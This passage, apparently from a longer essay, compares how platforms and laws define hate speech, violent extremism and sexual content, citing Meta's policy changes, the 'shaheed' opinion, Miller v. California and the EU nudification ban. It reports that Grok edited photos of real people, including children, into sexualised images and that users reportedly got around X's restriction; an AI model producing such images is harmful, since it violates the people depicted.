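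### Judging the words and knowing the facts

Most of these doubts arise for one of two reasons. The first is that the defining words are evaluative. A comparison is "dehumanising" or "degrading" if it denies people respect they are owed, so these words are as contestable as "hateful". Meta tries to replace the judgment with examples, such as comparing Jewish people to rats, but its list is open-ended and the general clause covers animals "culturally perceived as inferior". An annotator must then decide whose culture to consult, since calling someone a donkey might be a grave insult in one country and mild teasing in another.

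The verdict may also depend on facts absent from the text, such as who is speaking, to whom, about whom and why. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* explains that users can make a dehumanising comparison with an emoji, which reviewers have to recognise from context. A monkey emoji under a zoo photograph is harmless, but under a photograph of a Black footballer it is probably an attack. Sometimes the platform has the missing fact but does not show it to the reviewer. In one case, an Argentine user posted a political poem across eight images, and Meta removed it after moderators assessed only the one image that contained slurs. The Oversight Board recommended that moderators see the whole post before deciding.

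### Case B under two definitions

The user in Case B asks for jokes based on stereotypes about their own ethnic group. Suppose the assistant drafts one joke about the group arriving two hours late to every wedding and another comparing its members to rats. Whether each joke counts as hate speech depends on whether one applies Meta's policy or the UNESCO definition.

Meta's policy probably allows the wedding joke, regardless of who asks for it. The joke compares nobody to an animal, and calling a group late is much milder than the insults the policy lists, such as calling it dishonest, stupid or worthless. UNESCO's definition is wider and has no threshold of severity. It covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a group because of its ethnicity. Saying that an ethnic group is always late is mildly pejorative, so the joke falls within the definition.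 One could reply that affectionate teasing is not pejorative, but then the verdict depends on how one judges the joke's tone.

The rat joke is an attack on its face under both Meta's rule and UNESCO's sentence. Meta's exception for self-referential speech might still permit it if the user belongs to the group and clearly means no harm. Meta's rule is therefore more generous to the user, but applying it requires knowing the user's ethnicity, which the assistant cannot check. UNESCO's sentence has no such exception, so the assistant can apply it without knowing the user's ethnicity, but it would prohibit a good deal of ordinary family humour.

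The comparison is a little unfair to UNESCO, because its sentence describes hate speech in general and was not written as a rule for removing content. But if a developer copied the sentence into a guideline, the guideline would be just as broad.

### Meta moves the line

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and rewrote much of it. The sentence defining the category barely changed and still centred on direct attacks on people for a protected characteristic. Meta moved the category's boundary by changing the lists below that sentence.

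| Statement | Earlier text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are criminals" | Tier 1 violation | General allegations of criminality are in Tier 2, which does not protect immigrants |
| "Trans people don't exist" | Tier 1 violation, as a denial of existence | No clause on denying existence |
| Gay people are mentally ill | Tier 2 violation | Expressly allowed |
| Women are household objects | Tier 1 violation | Example deleted |
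| Black people are like farm equipment | Tier 1 violation, as a comparison to objects | Tier 1 violation, as a harmful stereotype |

The first row shows how a technical edit can change a verdict. Neither version gives immigrants Tier 2 protection, so moving general allegations of criminality down a tier made them permissible against immigrants. Internal talking points confirm this reading. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports that an Australian royal commission examined them in July 2026 and found that they list the first two statements in the table among those Meta allows.

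In a statement quoted by Keydar and colleagues, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the company had been limiting legitimate political debate, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. A critic quoted in Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules* saw the change as a way to win favour with the incoming Trump administration and cut costs. On either account, Meta changed how much hostile speech it would allow, and it did not claim to have found a better meaning for "attack". Anyone using Meta's policy to label a benchmark would need to relabel some items, even though their wording had not changed.

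The revision also created new doubts. Meta deleted "I hate" and "I despise" from its examples of contempt, but still promises in its policy rationale to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust" aimed at protected groups. A reader cannot tell whether "I hate" is now allowed or still prohibited as an expression of contempt. Meta also deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and may promote violence offline, so annotators now have less guidance on the rule's purpose when deciding doubtful cases.

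GCN reports that removals of hateful content fell by 79% after Meta's policy changes. The new wording cannot explain the whole fall, because Meta also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

In April 2025, the Oversight Board decided a case that spanned both versions of Meta's hate speech policy. One video showed a woman confronting a trans woman in a women's bathroom, and another showed a trans girl winning a race. Both captions misgendered their subjects. A majority upheld Meta's decision to leave the videos up. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports that the majority considered access to bathrooms and sports a matter of public debate, which calls for a high threshold before suppressing speech. PinkNews'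 *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that a minority found that both posts broke even the older, stricter rules, so expert readers disagreed about the earlier text as well.

The Oversight Board also objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new policy, arguing that rules must be framed neutrally to be legitimate. The word remains in Meta's current text. Neutral vocabulary would remove one sign of partisanship, but Meta would still have to choose which insults to allow.

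### One day of tweets in eight languages

Disputed cases like these reach the Board because they are hard, so they are weak evidence of how often it is doubtful whether an ordinary post is hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, started from all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. They sampled eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, and four countries where English dominates on Twitter. From each of these twelve groups, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted towards those with early engagement, for a total of 540,000.

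The annotators worked from Twitter's policy at the time. A tweet was hateful if it promoted or incited violence against a protected group or directly attacked one, and offensive if it was abusive or profane without targeting such a group. Everything else was neutral. Three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. They agreed only moderately. The first author then reviewed every tweet that any of the three had called hateful and corrected the labels he thought were wrong. This made the labels more consistent but gave one person's reading of the policy considerable weight. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet, without images.

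On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The researchers tested popular open-source classifiers, the commercial Perspective API and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. None could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful. To see why, the researchers read the non-hateful tweets among the 0.5% that the best classifier for each language or country scored as most hateful. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up 38% of that 0.5% on average across languages. Most of the other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, or depended on context or spelling. The classifiers thus made mistakes on questions that human readers also find difficult, namely whether an insult has a protected target and whether the speaker means it.

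GPT-5.1's errors are harder to interpret because its instructions used a broader definition of hate than the one the paper gives for the annotators. The broader definition included "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may be correct under the definition it was given.

The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at labelling each one as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so the researchers suggest using the software to choose which tweets human moderators read first.

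Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and doubtful cases do not explain why. Of the tweets that all three annotators had called hateful, 20.4% were gone, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had called hateful. The comparison rests on a few hundred tweets, and some users may have deleted their own, but it gives no sign that Twitter removed clear cases more readily than doubtful ones.

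## Violent extremism: a disputed political term and the use of lists

To apply a rule on violent extremism, an annotator usually has to decide whether a person or organisation is extremist, and then whether the text supports, praises or promotes them. Companies often make the first decision for the annotator by keeping a list of names. The second decision, about what counts as support, is harder to simplify.

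### A word that states cannot agree on

The United Nations General Assembly put terrorism on its agenda in 1972, under a title that included "misery, frustration, grievance and despair" among the causes of such violence. India proposed a comprehensive convention against terrorism in 1996. In July 2026 its ambassador was still urging other states to conclude it, according to Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*.

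The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* summarizes a 2025 debate that shows the obstacles to agreement. Delegations wanted to distinguish terrorism from legitimate struggles against colonial rule, racist regimes and foreign occupation. Some condemned terrorism by states, and one view was that the brutal treatment of occupied peoples is among the gravest forms of terrorism. India's ambassador, by contrast, argued that no grievance or political cause can excuse a terrorist act. A number of delegations thought it might be premature to call a treaty conference while states still disagreed on key concepts. The General Assembly has recommended another working group for its 2026 session.

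Governments may agree on who carried out an attack, whom they killed and why, and still disagree about whether it was terrorism. Suppose fighters from an occupied territory blow up an army checkpoint and kill four soldiers. One government may call this terrorism because it was political violence, while another calls it resistance because the dead were soldiers on occupied land. Others may ask why nobody used the word "terrorism" when the occupying army shelled a village the week before. Terrorism is in this respect an essentially contested concept, and the states arguing over it are often parties to the conflicts they describe. "Violent extremism" is even looser because it also requires a view on which opinions are extreme.

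### Two definitions and one campaign group

National laws and company policies have to use some definition in the meantime. *Part I Introductory* (2000) of Britain's Terrorism Act defines terrorism as a kind of action. Meta (2023) told the Oversight Board that its own rule concerns organisations and individuals.

| Element | Terrorism Act 2000 | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Using or threatening action that involves, among other things, serious violence, serious damage to property or danger to life | Proclaiming a violent mission or engaging in violence |
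| Aim | To influence a government or intimidate the public | None required |
| Motive | To advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause | None required |

Both definitions would cover the checkpoint bombing, which the exemption for struggles against occupation would exclude. The two definitions differ on damage to property. Palestine Action, a British group founded in 2020, obstructed and vandalised firms it linked to arming Israel. The British government banned it as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, after activists damaged two planes at an air base. Under the Act, serious damage to property can count as terrorism even if nobody is hurt, whereas an annotator using Meta's definition must first decide whether smashing machinery counts as "violence".

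The group's record is also mixed. According to The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026), lawyers for the group's co-founder said officials had found that only three of its 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism. The Home Office points to a 2024 raid on the defence firm Elbit Systems, in which a sledgehammer blow injured a police officer's spine. Neither definition in the table specifies how many actions must qualify as terrorism before the whole group does.

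British judges have also disagreed about the ban on Palestine Action. The High Court found it unlawful. *Palestine Action terror ban was lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (Glass and Kirk, 2026) reports that five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling in June 2026 and called the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression. The Supreme Court heard the group's challenge in November.

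### Moving the dispute into a list

Once an authority has listed an organisation as terrorist, annotators can classify it without having to define terrorism themselves. Whoever writes the list makes that difficult judgment, and two annotators who look up the same name will get the same answer.

Britain's ban on Palestine Action shows how much can depend on the decision to list a group. Before the ban in July 2025, holding a placard in support of the group was ordinary protest. By June 2026, police had made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for it, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The statutory definition of terrorism had not changed. Green observes in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that an already broad law now comes with broad powers for ministers.

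Meta keeps its own list but builds it partly from American ones. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an opinion from March 2024, explains that Meta's list is at least as extensive as the United States government lists it draws on, which name foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" and drug kingpins. The United States designated Palestine Action as a terrorist group in August 2026. If that put the group on one of the lists Meta uses, the American decision also changed what users in Britain may post about a British organisation.

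Getting off Meta's list is difficult. The company will not consider removing an organisation that those American lists still name, according to its response to the Board, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024). The organisation must also have given up violence and hate, and must not have become a symbol of them. Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022 and used its delisting process fewer than ten times.

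Users cannot read Meta's list. Meta argues that publishing it could weaken enforcement and endanger employees. Some groups have sued after learning they were on it. The company has also declined to publish regular totals. A journalist writing about a local militia can guess many of the listed names from the American lists, but cannot check whether the militia is among the rest.

Even a public list would leave some doubt about who is on it. Organisations split, rename themselves and set up media outlets, so Meta also records aliases, slogans, symbols and sub-groups. When an attacker belongs to no organisation, Meta designates the attack and then treats its perpetrators as designated individuals. Lists also change faster than trained models do. For example, a classifier that finished training before July 2025 could not reflect the British ban.

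### Support, praise and promotion

Listing an organisation doesn't settle what people may write about it. "Support" can cover anything from supplying weapons to holding a placard. Because the novelist Sally Rooney planned to give royalties to Palestine Action, her books can no longer be sold in Britain. The restriction depends on where the royalties would go, not on what the novels contain.

A ban on praising listed organisations can lead to the removal of accurate news reports. Until December 2023, Meta's definition of praise included speaking "positively" about a listed organisation. Meta removed an Urdu-language newspaper's post about the Taliban's announced plans to restore education for women and girls. The announcement was good news, so an accurate report of it was bound to sound positive. The Board overturned the removal.

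Meta then replaced "praise" with "glorification". A user glorifies a listed organisation by celebrating its violence as an achievement, or by claiming that the violence has a "moral, political, logical or other justification" that makes it acceptable or reasonable. This rule is narrower than the ban on praise, but "reasonable" is ambiguous. A political scientist may argue that a bombing campaign was a rational way to force a government to negotiate, and still think it was wicked. Whether that argument glorifies the campaign depends on whether "reasonable" means effective or justified.

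Under the same rule, Meta also removes "unclear references" to listed organisations, including humour whose intention is unclear. Users who post satire therefore have to make their intention obvious, which is hard to do in a deadpan parody of a terrorist's sermon.

The verb "promote" in Anthropic's policy can mean publicising a group as well as taking its side, and every news report of a terrorist threat publicises the group. Counter-extremism work is even harder to classify. A youth worker might ask an assistant for a realistic recruiting message to show teenagers how recruiters approach them. The message would endorse the group by design, and an exception for content that condemns the group would fit badly because the condemnation comes later, in the classroom.

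A United Nations special rapporteur has suggested that laws against terrorist propaganda should instead test whether the expression would, with reasonable probability, succeed in inciting a terrorist act. This test avoids disputes about the speaker's attitude, but it requires a prediction that an annotator can rarely make from a single text. The Board cites this standard and accepts that a private company may sometimes be stricter than a state.

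### The dispute over "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". It can also mean to bear witness, and people use it as a first name, as a surname, and to honour those who die in wars, attacks or natural disasters. Meta treated it as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on the list. The usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply, and each removal counted as a severe strike against the user's account. Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It began reconsidering the rule in 2020, could not agree on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023.

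The Board gave examples of posts that the ban would remove. In one, a resident complains about the condition of a local road named after a listed person, with "shaheed" in its name. In another, a human rights defender uses the word while describing how a state summarily executed a listed man. Annotators could agree perfectly that the ban covers both posts, even though neither necessarily praises violence.

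Meta had proposed two alternatives to the ban. It could first check whether an exception applied and then look for additional praise or signs of violence, or it could look only for the praise and signs of violence. The majority of the Board preferred the simpler check, with fewer signs. Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" if it

- shows a weapon,
- states an intention to use or carry one, or advocates doing so, or
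- refers to an attack that Meta has designated.

A post that breaks another rule should also be removed. The Board rejected military language and references to looting or property damage as criteria because they were too broad. It also restored the exceptions, because news reports on a listed person's death often show the person with weapons.

Some of the Board's evidence against the ban is weaker than it looks. After the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts using the word, which found only two that supported Hamas. But the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up. Nearly all of those described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or organisation, so the ban would not have covered them. The review therefore shows that the word has many innocent uses, but not much about how people use it for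 those on the list. The examples are better evidence, because they show that applying the ban correctly could still remove harmless posts.

A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or adopt the more cautious alternative. Some members stressed that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought the lack of good data on both the harm and the wrongful removals justified caution. The majority gave more weight to the ban's effect on Arabic speakers and Muslims. All the members accepted that the word has several meanings, but they differed over which mistakes were worse.

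Outside groups were similarly divided. The digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the opinion in *A step in the right direction*, while CyberWell's *Shaheed* described it as a loosening of Meta's policy on glorifying violence. Meta tested the proposal on real posts from countries where the word is common. In July 2024 it reported, without figures, that the three signs caught the most potentially harmful content, and agreed to implement the change in full.

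The new rule still requires judgment. Meta had warned that a post might call a listed man "shaheed" under a photograph of him with a gun and still be neutral discussion, which is hard to establish at scale. Reviewers no longer have to presume that the word is praise, but they may have to decide whether a three-line obituary is neutral.

### Reducing the reach of permitted content

Platforms also act against extremist material that breaks none of their rules. They call it "borderline content", but it differs from a borderline case because everyone is supposed to agree that it is permitted. *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values* (Macdonald and Vaughan, 2023) describes how companies leave such content online but make it harder to find. Companies can stop recommending it, lower it in search results or restrict sharing. Meta has said it will lower the search ranking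 of groups that do not qualify for its list but pose a demonstrable risk to public safety. YouTube reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

Supporters of these measures argue that they are milder than deletion. Some extremists also deliberately stay just within the rules. A common slogan is that freedom of speech does not include "free reach".

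In a shorter conference version of the paper, Macdonald and Vaughan object that being close to a line is not itself wrong. A driver doing 49 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50 has not broken the law. A platform needs some further reason to demote a permitted video, and YouTube's statement that it does not "necessarily want to recommend" such videos gives none. Heldt (2020), in *Borderline speech*, calls the category inherently indefinable because it depends on closeness to other categories that platforms often leave undefined. Users who cannot predict how a platform will treat them may say less.

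The comparison with a speed limit works only where the line is clear. When annotators cannot agree whether a sermon glorifies an attack, reducing its reach can be a compromise between leaving it up and taking it down, and a mistake harms the speaker less than a wrongful deletion would. Macdonald and Vaughan would still want the platform to name a legitimate aim, choose the least intrusive measure, notify the speaker, and allow an appeal. They note that transparency reports focus on content that breaks the rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much permitted content platforms demote.

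One proposed remedy is a closed list of the types of content that a platform may demote, with a definition for each type and independent oversight of additions. This would make the policy more predictable. But its proponents acknowledge that someone must still choose the types, and that an authoritarian government might choose very different ones.

The nearest a chatbot can come to demoting content in a feed is giving a deliberately weaker answer, such as a summary of a speech the user wanted in full. Macdonald and Vaughan's point about notice applies here too, because a user who receives a dull speech may not realise that the assistant made it weaker on purpose.

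### Case A without a list

In Case A, a novelist asks for a recruiting speech by the leader of an invented armed movement. The movement is on no list, so Meta's definition of glorification would not cover the speech, however stirring it was. If the novelist changed only the movement's name, to that of a listed organisation, the speech could become a violation, even though much of the danger lies in its persuasiveness, which would be the same in both versions.

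Without a list, the annotator must go back to the disputed definition. If the movement fights an occupying empire and attacks only its soldiers, many readers will see the leader as a hero, although Britain's definition would make similar conduct terrorism. The annotator then faces the same dispute as the United Nations. If the leader calls for bombs in crowded markets, few people will hesitate to call him an extremist, but novels need villains who can express their views.

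The Board's signs of violence, which it chose to separate the uses of one ambiguous word, do not help either. Almost any recruiting speech for an armed movement will advocate taking up weapons, so that sign would appear in the harmless versions as well as the dangerous ones.

A more useful test is what a real recruiter could do with the speech. A speech about a salt tax in an imaginary province, addressed to a character by name, would be of little use. A recruiter could use a speech that calls for attacks on migrants in present-day Marseille, or one that repeats a listed group's slogans under a new name, almost unchanged. An assistant should write the salt-tax speech and refuse the other two. Borderline speeches are set in an invented country but use familiar grievances, such as foreign troops, dead children and corrupt ministers. The assistant could make these harder to reuse by writing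 them as part of a scene, with interruptions from the crowd and details that matter only in the story.

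## Sexual content: degree, purpose and images that were not foreseen

Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit sexual content involving minors even in fiction, although a fictional setting can make other content, such as a recruiting speech, safer. OpenAI also removes sexual material involving minors from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. Bans on intimate imagery of real people are nearly as strict, with an exception only if the person shown consents. Developers treat other sexual content more flexibly. Whether an assistant will write erotica, draw a nude or answer a question about sexual health can depend on the product and the user's age, and often depends on how explicit the answer would be and what it is for.

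Even an absolute rule has borderline cases. It allows no excuse for a violation, including literary merit, but a reader must still decide whether there is a violation, for instance when a story never gives a character's age. Refusing is the sensible response to that kind of doubt, because a writer who is mistakenly refused loses only one scene.

### How explicit is too explicit?

A love scene can end with a kiss, end at the bedroom door, or go on to describe the sex, either briefly and vaguely or at length and in detail. A policy writer has to choose where on this scale "suggestive" and "explicit" each begin.

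American judges had the same difficulty with "obscene", the legal term for sexual material that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown the French film *Les Amants*. Ohio objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. Six of the nine justices voted to reverse, but no more than two joined any one opinion.

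Justice Potter Stewart thought states could punish only "hard-core pornography". He admitted he might never manage to define it, but wrote, "I know it when I see it". Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, asked who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity. Justice Arthur Goldberg found the film's love scene "fragmentary and fleeting". Justice John Harlan watched the same film and would have upheld the conviction, though he conceded that such cases depend in the end on how the material happens to strike jurors and judges.

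Stewart's remark is a fair description of how people use vague words, since most of us can sort the clear cases without a definition. It is much less useful as an instruction, because when two readers judge the same scene differently, neither can show the other where the mistake lies.

The threshold also changes over time. Justice William Brennan's opinion in the case quotes Learned Hand, a judge who suggested in 1913 that "obscene" should mark the "present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame". On this view, a scene can stop being obscene as attitudes change, even if the wording of the scene and the law stays the same.

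### What Miller leaves to the community

In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court tried to replace its justices' personal tests for obscenity with a common one. By then it had reversed 31 convictions only because at least five justices, each applying a separate test, found the material protected. Such a vote settles the case, but nobody can infer the rule from it, just as nobody could from a majority vote among annotators using different guidelines.

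Miller had mailed five brochures advertising illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope. When it decided his appeal, the Court set out three conditions, all of which a work must meet to be obscene.

| Condition | What the jury decides | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | Whether the work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex | The average person, applying the community's current standards |
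| Patent offensiveness | Whether the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way | State law defines the conduct; the community's standards decide what is offensive |
| Lack of value | Whether the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | A reasonable person |

The Court introduced the reasonable person standard later, when it ruled, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Pope v. Illinois (1987)*, that juries should not measure a work's value by local opinion. *Miller* had already protected serious works whether or not most people approved of their ideas. But it treated prurience and offensiveness as questions of fact with local answers, so that people in Maine or Mississippi do not have to accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate.

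The second condition makes a vague term clearer by requiring a state to list the conduct it covers, which tells a publisher roughly what to worry about. But the listed conduct must also be "patently offensive", which is a matter of degree.

Local and national standards both have drawbacks, and members of the Court have argued each side. In 1964 Brennan warned that if one town could condemn a film, distributors would be afraid to show it anywhere. The majority in *Miller* replied that a single national standard would keep films out of towns that had no objection to them. An assistant with users in many countries faces the same choice. One threshold for everyone will be too strict for some users and too lax for others, while separate thresholds require someone to find out what each place accepts.

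The majority in *Miller* accepted that two juries might reach different verdicts on the same material, and held that marginal cases do not make a law too vague to enforce. Brennan dissented, and Stewart joined his dissent. Brennan had come to believe that no formula could adequately separate obscenity from protected expression.

### What the content is for

Equally explicit works can deserve different verdicts. The Court's example in *Miller* was the medical textbook, which needs graphic illustrations of anatomy to train doctors. A drawing from a guide to breast self-examination might look much the same in an erotic magazine, and a filter that measures only visible skin would treat both uses alike.

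Policies therefore make exceptions for medicine, education and art, and applying them requires judging intent. Intent can mean the maker's purpose, the reader's purpose, or the purpose the work appears to serve. A doctor may draw a diagram to teach, but someone may buy it for other reasons. Warren argued in *Jacobellis* that courts must consider how people use material as well as what is in it. He thought a technical treatise on pornography might be inoffensive in most circumstances but obscene when sold to children. He also treated the posters for *Les Amants*, which promised frank love scenes, as some evidence of the film's theme.

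A chatbot usually can't verify the purpose a user gives. The *Miller* opinion repeats an earlier ruling that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not make an obscene book lawful, and "this is for my anatomy class" at the top of a prompt should likewise count for little. The task itself is usually better evidence. An assistant can answer a question about whether a contraceptive interacts with an antibiotic without knowing why the user asked, because the answer needs plain words for the body and gains nothing from an erotic tone.

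Art is harder to classify because a work can be both arousing and artistically valuable. Under *Miller*, courts judge the work "taken as a whole", which would protect a serious novel with a few explicit pages. When a novelist asks an assistant for one explicit scene, the assistant doesn't see the rest of the novel. It could ask for the surrounding chapter, but a user with no novel could make up a chapter.

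### Adult users and OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI once prohibited all sexual content, according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. In February 2025 it rewrote the Model Spec so that only sexual content involving minors counted as "prohibited". That revision introduced the permission for written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of what OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025), called a move away from "AI paternalism".

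The product lagged behind the document. Eight months later, in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company would apply its settings for teenagers to anyone whose age it could not confirm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*. The date then slipped, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, planned an "adult mode" for early 2026.

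Critics of the announcement included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). That is a reason to give adults more freedom, but the company still has to decide how much, and the phrase "appropriate contexts" leaves most of that decision to whoever applies the Spec.

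OpenAI has also added principles for users under 18. The rest of the Spec still applies to them, but the model should put their safety ahead of other goals. An age limit is also a chosen point on a scale. The majority in *Miller* teased Brennan about this, asking how a willing adult one month over the limit differs from a willing juvenile one month under it. An age limit has the advantage that anyone who knows a user's date of birth can apply it, but ChatGPT may not know that date.

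### Pictures of things that never happened

Suppose a website's policy forbids "intimate images of a person without their consent". Its writers assumed that a camera had recorded the body in any such image. A user then gives an AI system a photograph that a woman posted of herself in a winter coat, and has it redraw her in a bikini. She never posed for the new image, and the software estimated what her body looks like.

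If software alters a photograph to show a woman in a bikini, a reader who knows how the picture was made can still be unsure whether it is an intimate image of her. How revealing a bikini is may be a question of degree, but the doubt about whose body the picture shows would remain even if the software removed the bikini. This is open texture in Waismann's sense, because the case was not foreseen when the rule was written. Painters have always been able to invent a nude from a clothed sitter, but few people would have mistaken the painting for a record of the sitter's body, so a rule about photographs could safely ignore such paintings.

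The case became a public dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 through Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Users prompted it to edit pictures of real people, including children, to look sexually suggestive or entirely nude (The Washington Times, 2026). On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account's "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying subscribers.

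News outlets read that sentence in two ways. TechSpot (2026) took it to mean that Grok would no longer edit people into revealing clothing. Saudi Gazette's *X restricts Grok after outrage over AI-edited images of real people* (2026) took it to cover pictures of people already wearing such clothing. On the first reading, a user may still brighten the sky in a beach photograph of someone in swimwear but may not undress a woman in a coat. On the second, the rule forbids the edit to the beach photograph and allows the undressing. Given the complaints, X surely meant at least the first reading, and it could have removed the ambiguity with one word.

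X also announced that it would block users from generating pictures of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever this is illegal, according to DW. "Similar attire" is vague, since it might include a sports bra or a wet shirt. Limiting the block to places where such images are illegal resembles *Miller*'s deference to the community, but with national law in place of local taste. X must therefore determine which images each country's law prohibits. TechSpot mentioned reports that users could still easily get around the restriction.

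### What the European ban covers

The dispute also led to a law. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that lawmakers had pushed for a ban since the Grok controversy began. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added it in 2026.

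The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds a ban to the AI Act, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Consent lifts the ban only if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and given for that particular generation or manipulation.

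Under the recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, a depiction is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, whether or not it matches how they really look. The invented body that the software generates for the woman in the coat therefore counts as hers. The recitals also replace much of the judgment about degree with a list of intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts.

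| Image made without the person's consent | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| A clothed photograph altered to show the person realistically nude | Yes |
| A clothed photograph altered to show the person in a bikini | No, unless it exposes an intimate part or shows sexually explicit activity |
| An existing intimate photograph with a new background or heading | No, because the edit exposes nothing more |
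| A cartoonish nude of a real person with a physically impossible body | No |

The second row is surprising because X's statement specifically mentions bikinis. The recitals expressly exclude from the European ban partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, so X's own restriction is wider here, though other laws may still protect the person shown. A list of this kind lets a clothes shop offer virtual swimwear fittings without fear of breaking the ban, but people who want to humiliate someone can also use it to stop just short of what is banned. Some doubt about degree remains, because it is unclear how narrow a bikini must be before buttocks count as "exposed".

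The ban applies different tests to a system's maker and its user. A company may not market a system that is intended to produce the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a standard that leaves the regulator much to decide. Using a system breaks the ban only if the "deployer" means to produce such material, so an accidental nude does not count. The definition of a deployer in the EU AI Act's *Article 5* excludes personal, non-professional activity. The rule on use therefore does not cover a private person who uses AI at home to undress a neighbour in a photograph, although criminal law may apply.

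A parallel clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Even this ban has a narrow defence for acts that national law permits, such as police investigations, and the recitals extend that defence to testing whether a system complies.

AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) asked lawmakers to define consent precisely and to exclude people who do not exist. The final text does both. An assistant still cannot tell from an uploaded photograph whether the person in it is the user, a consenting friend or a stranger. For systems meant to make intimate images, the recitals ask for a reliable way of collecting and proving consent, which the photograph alone cannot establish.

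### Case C under two policies

Anthropic's ban on depicting or requesting sex acts rules out the fairly explicit love scene in Case C, even if the writer proves that they are forty. A less direct scene might be allowed. If the couple closes the bedroom door and the next paragraph begins at breakfast, the text arguably implies a sex act without depicting one. Adding a sentence or two about what happened in between would make the scene a borderline case, and annotators would have to decide how strongly a text can hint at a sex act before it counts as depicting one.

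OpenAI's answer depends on its Model Spec. If the Spec still treats erotica as it did in 2025, an adult writing a novel has about as appropriate a context as anyone could offer. Most of the doubt is then about the writer's age. Under the plan Altman announced, an adult who has not proved their age would get the teenage settings, and so probably no explicit scene.

Erotica is usually restricted to keep it from children. OpenAI's approach fits that purpose, but it requires the company to verify users' ages. Anthropic's clause avoids this requirement by applying the same rule to every user, but it also excludes scenes found in books that any bookshop sells.

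Suppose the writer wants to name the lover after a living actor. OpenAI bans non-consensual intimate content, and someone would have to decide whether prose can be "intimate content". The European ban probably does not reach a written scene, because its test of realism depends on a face, a voice or a body. The assistant can avoid the question by suggesting an invented name.

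## How agreement between annotators is measured

If two annotators disagree about whether the love scene in Case C depicts sex or only hints at it, they have found one borderline case. Before rewriting the clause, a developer needs to know how often annotators disagree like this. The usual method is to have two or more people label the same items independently and compare their labels.

Raw agreement is the share of items that receive the same label from both annotators. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because most items belong to one category. In the random sample of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected, only 0.29% were hateful. Two annotators who labeled every tweet "not hateful" without reading any would agree on all of them. Chance-corrected scores are designed to discount this sort of agreement.

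### Correcting for chance

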